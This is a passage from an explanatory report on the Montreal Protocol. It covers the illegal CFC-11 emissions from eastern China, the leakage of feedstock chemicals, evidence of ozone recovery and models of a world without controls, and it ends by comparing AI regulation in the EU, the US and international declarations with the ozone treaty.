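A rough calculation shows how a slower decline implies emissions. In 2016 the air contained about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11, or some 5.3 million tonnes. At a lifetime of 57.5 years, the value in Montzka's main model, about 92,000 tonnes should have broken down that year. A fall of 1 part per trillion is only about 23,000 tonnes, so people must have released about 69,000 tonnes to make up the difference.

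Montzka's group did this calculation more carefully and got emissions of 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, compared with 54,000 ± 3,000 for 2002 to 2012. The increase was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about a quarter. Assuming a different atmospheric lifetime for CFC-11 would raise or lower both totals but change the difference between them much less.

A change in the winds was another possible explanation. If they had started to carry less CFC-11 up to where sunlight destroys it, the decline would have slowed without any new emissions. Montzka's group was still considering this possibility when it presented the slowdown at scientific meetings in 2016. Three-dimensional models later suggested that changes in the winds might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

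Two other observations pointed to new emissions. First, the difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern Hemisphere, where people release most of it, and the Southern Hemisphere had grown by 50 percent. In the models, changes in the winds alone could not produce this. Second, in samples from Mauna Loa, a mountain observatory in Hawaii that receives air from eastern Asia, two industrial gases, HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them.

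Old foam was an unlikely source. The CFC-11 still held in existing products would have had to leak at twice the rate of fifteen years earlier, with a sudden jump after 2012. Demolishing insulated buildings might release more gas, but this should have happened first in the richer countries that had used most of the foam in the 1970s, and American emissions were falling. Accidental production in other chemical processes should have been small. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11 and not reporting it. No other main CFC had shown a sustained rise in emissions since the controls began.

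### Tracing the source

Using air samples from Hawaii, researchers could trace the emissions to eastern Asia but not to a province or a factory. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed the search with data from two stations closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Instruments there measure the air many times a day. For each reading, researchers use a weather model to estimate where the air had been over the previous days. They then look for the pattern of emissions that best reproduces all the readings.

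The increase was largest in eastern China. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*, a later study of a related chemical, reports that CFC-11 emissions there were 7,000 ± 4,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. Rigby's group calculated that this was at least 40 to 60 percent of the worldwide increase. But the two stations could reliably detect emissions only from the part of China where about 35 percent of its people live, so the group could not tell from the measurements whether the rest of the increase came from western China, another country or several.

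In July 2018, two months after Montzka's paper, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, published evidence that eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11 to make foam. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) describes the practice as common in the industry, based on conversations with company executives. Independent laboratories later found CFC-11 in foam samples that some of the companies had supplied.

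The investigators thought this use could explain most of the extra emissions. They had contacted only 25 producers, according to Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers*, so extending their findings to the whole industry required some guesswork. But the interviews were consistent with the atmospheric evidence, which had different weaknesses.

The investigators thought that as many as 3,500 small and medium-sized firms might have switched to CFC-11 because enforcement was lax and the legal alternative, HCFC-141b, had become scarcer. Treaty members were phasing out HCFC-141b, although the Multilateral Fund had earlier helped many foam factories adopt it. If the investigators are right, tightening the rules on a substitute pushed some firms back to the original chemical.

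### The decline of 2018 to 2020

China inspected factories and announced stricter enforcement. Its plastics industry association started a campaign against illegal foam chemicals, which EIA welcomed. Emissions then fell quickly, as measurements by NOAA and a separate international network showed. These are the later estimates, corrected for changes in the winds, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | Worldwide | Eastern China |
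|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2018 (China: 2014–2017) | 69 ± 10 | about 15 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

The error margins on the worldwide estimates are wide mainly because nobody knows exactly how long the gas lasts in the atmosphere. The year-to-year change is more certain. Emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. By early 2020 the concentration of CFC-11 was declining faster than at any time since regular measurements began in the 1970s. The decline began before the coronavirus pandemic, so the economic slowdown cannot explain it.

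The measurements from Korea and Japan also showed when production had probably stopped. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and the process usually also yields some CFC-12. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China had been higher than expected after 2013, and they declined one or two years before CFC-11 emissions did. The timing fits factories closing first and foam makers then using up their supplies. It also suggests that some production ended before the findings became public.

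Eastern China accounts for only about 60 ± 30 percent of the worldwide decline in CFC-11 emissions, so someone elsewhere probably cut emissions too. Chinese inspectors found little illegal production, and in 2021 EIA complained in *Unexpected CFC-11 emissions* that the enforcement data still did not explain the scale of the emissions.

Much of the illegal gas is also still inside foam. Only part of it escapes during manufacture, so the observed emissions imply that factories made perhaps 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. By the start of 2020 this had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the banks. The range is wide because so little is known about the production. Even so, if production does not resume, the extra chlorine should never exceed 60 parts per trillion, less than 2.5 percent of the chlorine from other gases. Had production continued, the extra chlorine could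 have reached 300 parts per trillion by 2100.

The breach was serious but fixable. It had gone on for about five years before scientists were confident enough to publish, and most of the excess was gone within about eighteen months of publication. The countries' own production reports had not shown it.

### Places without stations

The stations at Gosan and Hateruma happened to be downwind of the largest source, but much of the world has no equivalent stations. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* shows that worldwide emissions of this foam chemical rose by 3,000 ± 1,200 tonnes a year over the period, although countries reported making less of it. Emissions had, if anything, fallen in the four regions that stations could observe well, but those regions, which include the United States and eastern Asia, accounted for only about 30 percent of the world total. The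 researchers could not say where the increase came from, or whether the cause was old appliances or new production.

At their meeting in November 2026, members discussed building monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how host countries would operate them. They were also negotiating over money, data sharing and liability. A government may well hesitate to host an instrument that could show its own or its neighbour's factories breaking the rules. Members also failed to agree on stronger measures against illegal trade and will discuss these again in 2027.

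### The exemption for raw materials

The treaty has never banned the production of CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals for use as feedstock, the raw material for making other products. Very little feedstock should reach the air, because the process turns it into something else. In the early 1990s the technology panel estimated that well-run plants lost about 0.5 percent. It also expected feedstock use to shrink, because one of the main feedstocks was carbon tetrachloride, used to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, which were about to be phased out.

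Both expectations were wrong. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that feedstock use grew by 163 percent from 2000 to 2024. It estimates that about 3.6 percent of a typical feedstock escapes, roughly seven times the original figure. Production accounts for 2.5 percentage points of this, transport for 0.5 and conversion into the final product for 0.6. For carbon tetrachloride, the loss is 4.3 percent.

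Scientists had seen signs of the problem earlier. Western, Vollmer and colleagues found in *Global increase of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons from 2010 to 2020* (2023) that five lesser-known CFCs had become more abundant after the worldwide ban. Concentrations of CFC-13 and CFC-113a had been rising for some time. According to an article on the research in The Conversation, CFC-114a and CFC-115 had been stable and CFC-112a had been falling until all three began to rise around 2013 or 2014.

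CFC-113a and CFC-114a are intermediates in one method of making HFC-134a, and CFC-115 is a by-product of making HFC-125. Replacing CFCs with HFCs under the treaty had thus created a new source of CFCs. A 2024 modelling study, *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*, suggests that some of this production goes unreported. Nobody has explained the rise in CFC-13.

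The five gases do little damage for now. Their emissions in 2020 affected ozone about 9 percent as much as that year's CFC-11 emissions did, according to *Five Ozone-Depleting CFCs Increased Globally From 2010-2020*, from ESSIC, a research centre at the University of Maryland. But the gases last between 52 and 640 years in the atmosphere, so small leaks accumulate.

Carbon tetrachloride matters more. In 2021 and 2022, eastern China's emissions of it had as much effect on ozone as 6,600 ± 1,500 tonnes of CFC-11 a year. That is about the size of the region's illegal CFC-11 excess from 2014 to 2017, which alarmed the Montreal Protocol's whole membership.

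Reimann and colleagues project what the leaks would do to the recovery of the ozone layer, using equivalent chlorine over the middle latitudes:

| Feedstock leakage from 2024 | Total emissions in 2050 (thousand tonnes, as CFC-11) | Return to 1980 chlorine level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2065 |
| 0.5 percent, as once assumed | 30 | 2066 |
| Current rates | 63 (55–75) | 2073 (2072–2077) |

The usual recovery date of 2066 for equivalent chlorine therefore assumes a lower leakage rate than factories now have. At current rates, recovery would be delayed by about seven years (range six to eleven). If feedstock use kept growing until 2050 as fast as it has in the past decade, the delay would be well over ten years.

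An industry association's response, *Emissions of ozone depleting substances used as feedstocks* (2026), points out that the current-rates projection assumes leakage will not improve before 2100. This is fair, since better-run plants could leak less. But plants have had no obligation to improve since members first urged countries to minimise these emissions in 1990, so it is not obvious why they would start now.

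As countries cut HFCs under the Kigali Amendment, factories will need less feedstock to make them. But hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), a group of replacements that warm the climate very little, are often made from carbon tetrachloride. Use of carbon tetrachloride as a feedstock has grown by 4 to 5 percent a year since 2014, mainly because of HFO production. Western, who worked on both studies, called the situation "quite ironic" in Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected* and compared it to charging an electric car with power from fossil fuels.

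The illegal CFC-11 was in some ways easier to correct because, once scientists had found it, governments could point to a rule that someone was breaking. For feedstocks, the treaty requires countries to report how much they produce but does not limit how much may leak. Members based this exemption on an estimate from the early 1990s and did not revise it when measurements no longer matched the estimate. Reimann and colleagues think that cutting leaks of carbon tetrachloride would shorten the delay most, and that factories could separate and destroy some unused by-products, such as CFC-115.

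## What the controls achieved, and how much was luck

According to the Ozone Secretariat, countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The stratosphere responds more slowly. The level of chlorine and bromine over Antarctica peaked around 2000, and WMO reports that it has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. Most of what the controls achieved is harm avoided, which can only be estimated using models of a world in which CFC use kept growing. Luck also prevented some harm, because CFCs contain chlorine, which destroys ozone much less effectively than the related element bromine.

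### Telling recovery from weather

Either of the last two ozone holes could easily mislead if considered alone. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Scientists measure a hole's severity partly by its mass deficit, the mass of ozone needed to restore the thinned air to 220 Dobson units. The 2025 deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average peak of 50.1 million tonnes from 1990 to 2010.

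A year later the hole was the seventh largest on record. According to NOAA (2026), it covered an average of 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October. It peaked on 18 September at 27.1 million square kilometres, about 90 percent of the record set in 2000. Weather systems that usually rise from the lower atmosphere and disturb the winds around Antarctica were weak that August and September, so the ring of winds was wider than usual and more of the air inside it was cold enough for the chlorine reactions on polar clouds.

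The amount of chlorine overhead barely changed between the two years. Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research for many years, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger at the chemical levels of 2000. By that estimate, a quarter-century of falling chlorine reduced the hole by perhaps a tenth to a sixth, while one year's weather moved it from near the bottom of the rankings to near the top.

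In a statement about the 2025 hole, published by the Ozone Secretariat, Newman also said that holes now form later in the season and break up earlier. The 2025 hole did break up early, but its ozone loss also started relatively early, in late August, according to WMO. Holes vary too much from year to year for a single one to confirm or rule out a trend.

In *Emergence of healing in the Antarctic ozone layer*, Solomon and colleagues (2016) reduced the noise by looking at September instead of October. By October, chlorine has usually destroyed nearly all the ozone at the worst-affected altitudes, so slightly less chlorine makes little difference. In September, ozone is still being destroyed at a rate that depends on the amount of chlorine. They found that the September hole had shrunk by more than 4 million square kilometres since 2000, and attributed over half of this to the decline in chlorine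 and bromine. Ozone had also increased at the altitudes where their model predicted it would.

One awkward exception in their study was the October 2015 hole, which was the largest recorded for that month. The Calbuco volcano in Chile had erupted that April, and volcanic particles provide extra surfaces for the chlorine reactions. The model reproduced the large hole when it included these particles. The explanation is reasonable, but it means the result depended on a model to remove the effects of volcanoes and weather from a short record.

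Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, tested more formally whether natural variation could have produced the same pattern. They borrowed a method that climate scientists use to identify human influence on temperature:

1. Run models many times with the same decline in ozone-depleting substances but different weather. Averaging the runs cancels most of the weather and leaves a "fingerprint", the pattern of ozone increase expected in each month at each altitude.
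2. Measure how much ozone varies in the models from weather alone.
3. Compare satellite measurements since 2005 with the fingerprint, and check whether they match it more closely than natural variation could explain.

By 2018 the match was strong enough for 95 percent confidence. The pattern is more convincing than a simple upward trend, because a change in the winds would probably not add ozone in the same months and at the same altitudes. The study attributes the slow detection to chlorine, which makes springtime ozone more sensitive to weather, so natural variation is greatest in the season when scientists most want to see a recovery.

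Kessenich and colleagues (2023), in *Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes*, found that October ozone in the middle of the stratosphere, at the core of the hole, had fallen by 26 percent since 2004. They linked the decline to changes in the air descending into this layer. They also saw signs of recovery in early spring, so their results only partly conflict with the September findings. The October decline suggests that falling chlorine may not improve every part of the hole on schedule.

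### When the ozone layer should recover

If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the UN's 2022 assessment and may soon be out of date. The World Meteorological Organization has released the executive summary of the 2026 edition, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

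Ozone outside the poles is expected to recover before chlorine returns to its 1980 level, which should happen around 2066. Much of this difference is due to carbon dioxide cooling the stratosphere, so the Protocol deserves only part of the credit for the expected recovery there.

The leaks of exempt raw materials that Reimann and colleagues studied could push these dates back. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these leaks and a newer threat, debris from spacecraft, could together delay recovery by up to a decade.

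### Modelling a world without controls

To estimate what the controls prevented, researchers run the same atmospheric model twice. One run uses actual and expected emissions of the chemicals. The other assumes that emissions kept growing as if no government had intervened. Researchers call the difference between the runs the "world avoided".

Newman and colleagues (2009) ran the best-known simulation of a world without the controls in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* They assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 percent a year. In their model, the world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, relative to 1980. The 2022 ozone assessment put actual ozone outside the polar regions at about 2 percent below its level before 1980.

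The loss accelerated in the model because ozone, temperature and winds affected one another. With less ozone to absorb sunlight, the stratosphere cooled and more air rose over the tropics. The rising air cooled the lower stratosphere there until chlorine reactions like those over Antarctica could start. Tropical ozone at that height held steady until about 2053 and was almost gone by 2058. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitude summer. EPA's 1987 forecast, which left out these effects, did not reach a 50 percent loss until 2100.

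Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) studied a shorter period in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*. They used recorded weather up to 2013, so their model did not have to predict the winds. Without the Protocol, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40 percent larger by 2013, and ozone over the northern middle latitudes about 15 percent below normal. The unusually cold winter of 2011 would have produced a deep hole over the Arctic too, with ozone below 120 Dobson units in places.

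CFCs also trap heat. *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young et al., 2021) estimated that uncontrolled growth in CFC use would have added about 2.5°C to global warming by the end of this century. The gases would trap enough heat to cause about 1.7°C of that. The other 0.8°C or so would arise because plants grow less under strong ultraviolet light and take up less carbon dioxide. This second figure is less certain because biologists have tested plants under much smaller increases in ultraviolet light than the model produces. Young's group therefore tried several strengths for the effect and got a range of 0.5 to 1.0°C.

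### How much depends on steady growth

All three studies assume that CFC use would have kept growing by about 3 percent a year. That is slower than the actual growth after 1983, and less than half the rate RAND had forecast for the United States. But even 3 percent growth would multiply production about fifteenfold between 1972 and 2065.

The scenario of 3 percent annual growth seems less far-fetched when expressed per person. Growing at that rate from its 1972 level, production of the two main CFCs would reach about 12.5 million tonnes in 2065, or 1.25 kilograms for each of some 10 billion people. Americans in 1973 were already using roughly 2 kilograms each, more than half of it in spray cans. The average person in 2065 would therefore use less than an American did in 1973, which is plausible in a richer world with more air conditioning.

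The growth rate matters much more for the later dates than for the earlier ones. A simple calculation shows this, for a gas that lasts 100 years in the atmosphere, with a stock in 1987 equal to fifteen years of releases:

| Yearly growth in releases after 1987 | Stock in 2020, relative to 1987 | Stock in 2065, relative to 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 times | 4.1 times |
| 1.5 percent | 3.2 times | 7.8 times |
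| 3 percent | 4.0 times | 17 times |
| 5 percent | 5.7 times | 55 times |

Across the table, the stock varies by a factor of about two in 2020 and thirteen in 2065. Even a freeze at the 1987 rate would have left more than two and a half times as much of the gas in the air by 2020. Severe ozone loss by the 2020s is therefore a fairly safe conclusion, but the 67 percent figure for 2065 depends heavily on the assumed growth rate.

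A more serious problem with the 2065 figure is that it assumes nobody would have reacted. With a sixth of the world's ozone gone by 2020 and a hole over the Arctic in cold years, governments would surely have restricted CFCs at some point. The 2065 result shows where unrestricted growth leads, but it is a poor guide to what people would have let happen. The same caution applies to the 2.5°C of avoided warming, and to EPA's 2020 estimate that the controls will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. It would be fairer to compare the controls that governments adopted with similar controls adopted later.

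### What the aerosol bans bought

The early bans removed a slice of emissions, but other uses kept growing. If total releases grow at a rate g and a ban removes a share s of them, releases return to their old level after this many years:

ln(1/(1 − s)) / g

American spray cans used more than a quarter of the world's main CFCs in the early 1970s, and their use of CFCs eventually fell by about 95 percent. That amounts to a cut of about 27 percent in world use. If the remaining use grew by 3 percent a year, it would take a little over ten years to return to the earlier level. It would take about six years at 5 percent growth and only four and a half at 7 percent. World production did not pass its earlier peak until about 1987, though the American ban was not the only reason for the delay.

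Cutting CFC emissions from American spray cans had a modest direct effect on the atmosphere. If the cans had kept releasing CFCs at the 1973 rate until 1987, they would have added about 2.3 million tonnes, or nearly three years of world production at the 1972 rate. The extra chlorine would have been roughly 0.25 parts per billion, about 7 percent of the later peak in the stratosphere. It would have been about twice as much if spray-can sales had grown by 7 percent a year. Either way, the federal ban was responsible for only part of the reduction.

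Regulation then stalled for seven years between EPA's notice of a production cap and the signing of the Protocol, which used up about as much time as the bans had gained. The bans may even have contributed to the delay, because they removed the product the public most associated with ozone loss.

Besides directly cutting emissions, the bans showed that a large industry could give up CFCs without much trouble, and they gave the American government a reason to want other countries to catch up. It is hard to say how much these effects mattered in 1987, but if they brought the Protocol forward by even two or three years, that probably did more good than the direct cut in emissions.

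### What ten more years of delay would have cost

Suppose that companies phase out a gas steadily over ten years. In one case they start immediately, and in the other they start after ten more years of 3 percent growth. The stock again begins at fifteen years of releases, and the table gives its peak in the same unit:

| Lifetime of the gas | Peak if the phase-out starts now | Peak after ten years' delay | Delay in recovery |
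|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years (close to CFC-12) | 18.4 | 29.0 | 55 years |
| 52 years (CFC-11) | 17.3 | 25.8 | 31 years |

Waiting ten years delays recovery by 30 to 50 years, because people can add the gases much faster than sunlight destroys them. Growth in releases explains only part of this delay. Recovery would have come 44 years later even if releases of the longer-lived gas had stayed flat during the extra decade.

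For the 100-year gas, more drastic action would not make up for a late start. Even an overnight worldwide ban after the ten-year delay would leave recovery about 30 years behind the gradual phase-out that started on time. By the same calculation, a single year of delay sets recovery back several years, and the setback gets longer as use grows.

The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the gas escapes as soon as companies make it, whereas foams and refrigerators hold it for years. It also measures the gas rather than the ozone loss. A ten-year delay after 1987 would have been hard to sustain, since the evidence that chlorine caused the Antarctic hole was complete by 1988. The more realistic danger was a delay in the science. If nobody had proposed the chlorine theory until the mid-1980s, researchers would have discovered the hole with no explanation ready and no treaty under negotiation.

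### If industry had used bromine

Paul Crutzen shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland for showing that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone. In his Nobel lecture, he concluded that "mankind has been extremely lucky". If the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, the world would have faced "a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and at all seasons" during the 1970s. Chemists would probably not yet have had the knowledge to identify the problem or the instruments to measure it. He noted that nobody had considered what chlorine or bromine might do to the stratosphere before 1974.

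Atom for atom, bromine destroys about 60 times as much ozone as chlorine. Most of the chlorine is held in stable compounds that don't destroy ozone, but bromine's equivalents are less stable. Bromine atoms barely react with methane, so they form little acid, and sunlight quickly breaks up the other compounds that could hold them. Much of the bromine therefore stays active all year and at all latitudes, even without polar clouds to release it.

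A rough calculation supports Crutzen's worry. In the early 1970s the air held some 4 million tonnes of CFCs. The same weight of Halon-1301, which has one bromine atom per molecule, would come to about 150 parts per trillion. Multiplying by 60 to convert bromine to equivalent chlorine gives 9 parts per billion, more than two and a half times the actual peak of 1997. The halon would have taken some years to reach the stratosphere and release its bromine, so the worst ozone losses would have come towards the end of the decade.

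Industry had reasons to prefer chlorine to bromine, but none concerned ozone. Bromine is rarer and more expensive. Many bromine compounds also break down sooner, and the closest bromine equivalent of CFC-12 lasts only two or three years in the air. A world that relied on such short-lived compounds would have had less bromine in the stratosphere and could have recovered quickly after a ban. But the bromine compound Halon-1301 lasts for more than half a century, and engineers used it as a refrigerant in some very cold freezers. They could plausibly have used more of it.

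Crutzen may have been slightly too pessimistic about detection. Stations around the world had been measuring ozone since the late 1950s, so scientists would have noticed a large loss over populated countries. Explaining the loss would have been harder, because the first detailed study of bromine in the stratosphere appeared in 1975 and researchers first measured active chlorine there in 1976. Scientists might have spent several years arguing about the cause while exposure to ultraviolet light increased.

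### Chance and strategy

Luck also helped in less dramatic ways. The dispute over supersonic airliners had already drawn chemists into studying the stratosphere, so Molina and Rowland could build on that work by comparing chlorine with nitrogen oxides. The worst early ozone losses happened over Antarctica, where almost no one lives. How far the hole stays from populated areas still depends partly on the winds. According to *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026), what remained of the 2025 hole shifted unusually far towards South America that November and December.

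Governments were lucky that chlorine left them room for error, but they also had bad luck with the models. The estimates of global ozone loss happened to fall, making the problem look less serious, just when EPA was deciding whether to cap production.

For CFCs, the answer to Morone and Woodhouse's question about luck and strategy depends on the period. From the 1930s to 1974 there was no strategy, because nobody knew of the danger, and only the chemistry of chlorine kept the damage small. From 1974 to 1987 governments had a partial strategy that slowed the accumulation of CFCs, but without the Protocol it would only have postponed serious ozone losses, by perhaps a decade.

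Strategy deserves most of the credit for the progress after 1987. The 1998 UN assessment projected that the treaty and its revisions would prevent nearly nine-tenths of the equivalent chlorine otherwise expected in 2050. Luck could not have achieved this while factories kept producing the chemicals responsible.

This success still depended on luck. Thirteen years passed between the theory and the Protocol, and the controls of 1987 were too weak to stop CFCs from accumulating. Governments had time to correct that mistake because the damage grew slowly and was worst over Antarctica, where few people live. If chlorine had been as destructive as bromine, the same steps on the same dates would have come far too late.

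## AI rules so far, and proposals that follow the ozone treaty

By December 2026 several governments had taken early, partial steps on advanced AI but had seldom revised them in response to new evidence of danger. Most of the rules cover testing models or disclosing information about them, and don't limit what companies can build. Some apply only to models whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them, exceeds a set threshold. More compute usually produces a more capable model, so lawmakers use it as a rough sign of risk.

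| Measure | What it requires or restricts | Who can tighten it | What could prompt tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Safety testing and incident reports for models above 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Better training methods or hardware; a warning from a scientific panel |
| EU Digital Omnibus, 2026 | Bans "nudification" apps; delays other duties | EU lawmakers | Nothing specified |
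| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans and incident reports from large developers | State legislatures | In California, a yearly official review of the law's definitions |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary government access to some models before release | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), for the threshold only | Classified tests of hacking ability |
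| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Promises on testing, disclosure and alerts | The signatories | Nothing specified |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal, November 2026 | Nothing yet | Member states | Nothing specified |

### A threshold that Europe can move

Under the EU AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must assess and reduce the models' risks, test for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed AI treaties, notes that the Act leaves revision of this threshold to the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its panel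 of independent scientists. These powers are the closest equivalent in current AI law to the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, which tighten existing limits without ratification.

The power matters because a fixed threshold goes out of date. As companies spend more on computing, more models cross it, including some that are no longer remarkable. But training methods also improve, so a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, and a dangerous model may stay below the threshold. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years, and regulators would have to lower the threshold 27-fold to keep covering it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months, whereas the Protocol's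 members had to review their limits only every four years.

Europe's biggest revision of the Act so far, the Digital Omnibus, changed other parts of it. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). High-risk systems are those that have sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, or are parts of regulated products. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) announced the start of that ban.

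The Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards that companies needed were late, not because of the level of risk. The ban dealt with a harm that had identifiable victims. It resembles the restrictions on orchard sprays that killed bees, where people could quickly see the damage and trace it to its cause. The ban is evidence that Europe can tighten its AI rules for harms like that, but much weaker evidence that it would do so for a danger nobody has yet observed, as was the case with CFCs.

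### American rules

California and New York require large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Under California's law, SB 53, the state's technology department reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend changes to the legislature, so every tightening needs a new law. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency revise its training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the governor vetoed the bill.

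States also acted first on CFC sprays, and the federal government followed with a national ban. On AI, however, an executive order of December 2025 sought to override state laws, according to *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper sceptical of strict controls. In March 2026 the administration urged Congress to set a single national standard instead.

The federal government had also dropped an early step of its own, President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and let the commerce secretary change that threshold. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 because his administration wanted lighter regulation to help American companies compete, not because of evidence that the models had become safer.

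Some oversight returned in voluntary form in June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text of the order, which sets up the following process:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
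2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. It can also choose those partners together with officials.

The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Koonin reports that the president withdrew the draft because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI. Some of the president's senior economic advisers wanted to go much further, arguing that companies should release frontier models only after demonstrating their safety, which is the strong form of precaution.

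One advantage of the process over compute thresholds is that officials measure the ability they are worried about, and the NSA director can change the cutoff as tests improve. But outsiders cannot tell whether this is happening. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline without disclosing its contents or who had seen it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside knew which models the framework covered, and called it a "de facto" licensing system.

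The ozone assessments were persuasive largely because scientists wrote them openly. Officials may have good reasons to keep hacking tests secret, but a secret threshold gives Congress and other countries nothing comparable to rely on.

### Declarations without limits

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration, also known as the Paris Call, on 9 November 2026. The governments included France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not list the United States, China, Google or Meta as signatories.

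The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers said they would keep the means to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion. The text contains no deadlines, numerical limits or procedure for tightening the commitments.

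The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no limits either, but it was a binding treaty, and the resolution that accompanied it led to talks on limits within two years. The Paris signatories set no date for such talks. The provision on reporting may be the most useful part of their declaration, because it covers "precursor signals" of serious harm as well as incidents. If companies reported these signals reliably, governments could learn of a problem earlier than they did with ozone. For now, the signatories only recognise the value of strengthening these reports.

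Two weeks later, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent oversight, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about incidents and near misses. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic supply of computing power. These pools would somewhat resemble the Protocol's Multilateral Fund, except that they would widen access to a useful product instead of paying for countries to give up a dangerous one.

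A one-year deadline could be met. Formal negotiations on the Montreal Protocol took only nine months, but by then governments had been discussing ozone controls for more than six years, had a convention in place, and could use a large international assessment of the science.

### Agreements in stages

Researchers have proposed much stronger arrangements. Several include parts of the ozone treaty's design, but few authors seem to have started from that treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers on AI institutions frequently discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. The other precedents it lists include bodies for aviation, climate science, particle physics and finance, but not the ozone treaty.

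Some AI proposals cite the ozone treaty but borrow little from it. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose national bans on the most advanced AI development outside one international body, and offer the CFC phase-out as a precedent. They write that scientists discovered that CFCs were making a hole in the ozone layer, and the world then agreed to switch to safer HFCs. But governments signed the Protocol before scientists had confirmed the cause of the hole. They agreed at first only to halve CFC use, and later had to restrict HFCs too. The treaty also never gave a single institution the sole right to make anything. The CFC case does support the more general point that governments can agree to give up a profitable technology.

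Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, borrow much more of the structure without citing ozone. Their examples of framework conventions are the UN treaties on climate change and organised crime. Governments would first agree on goals, principles and a regular conference of members, and then negotiate binding protocols on particular problems, as they did with the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. The first protocol would cover threats to public safety and sort AI systems into four tiers:

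- Systems with negligible global risk would need no international rules.
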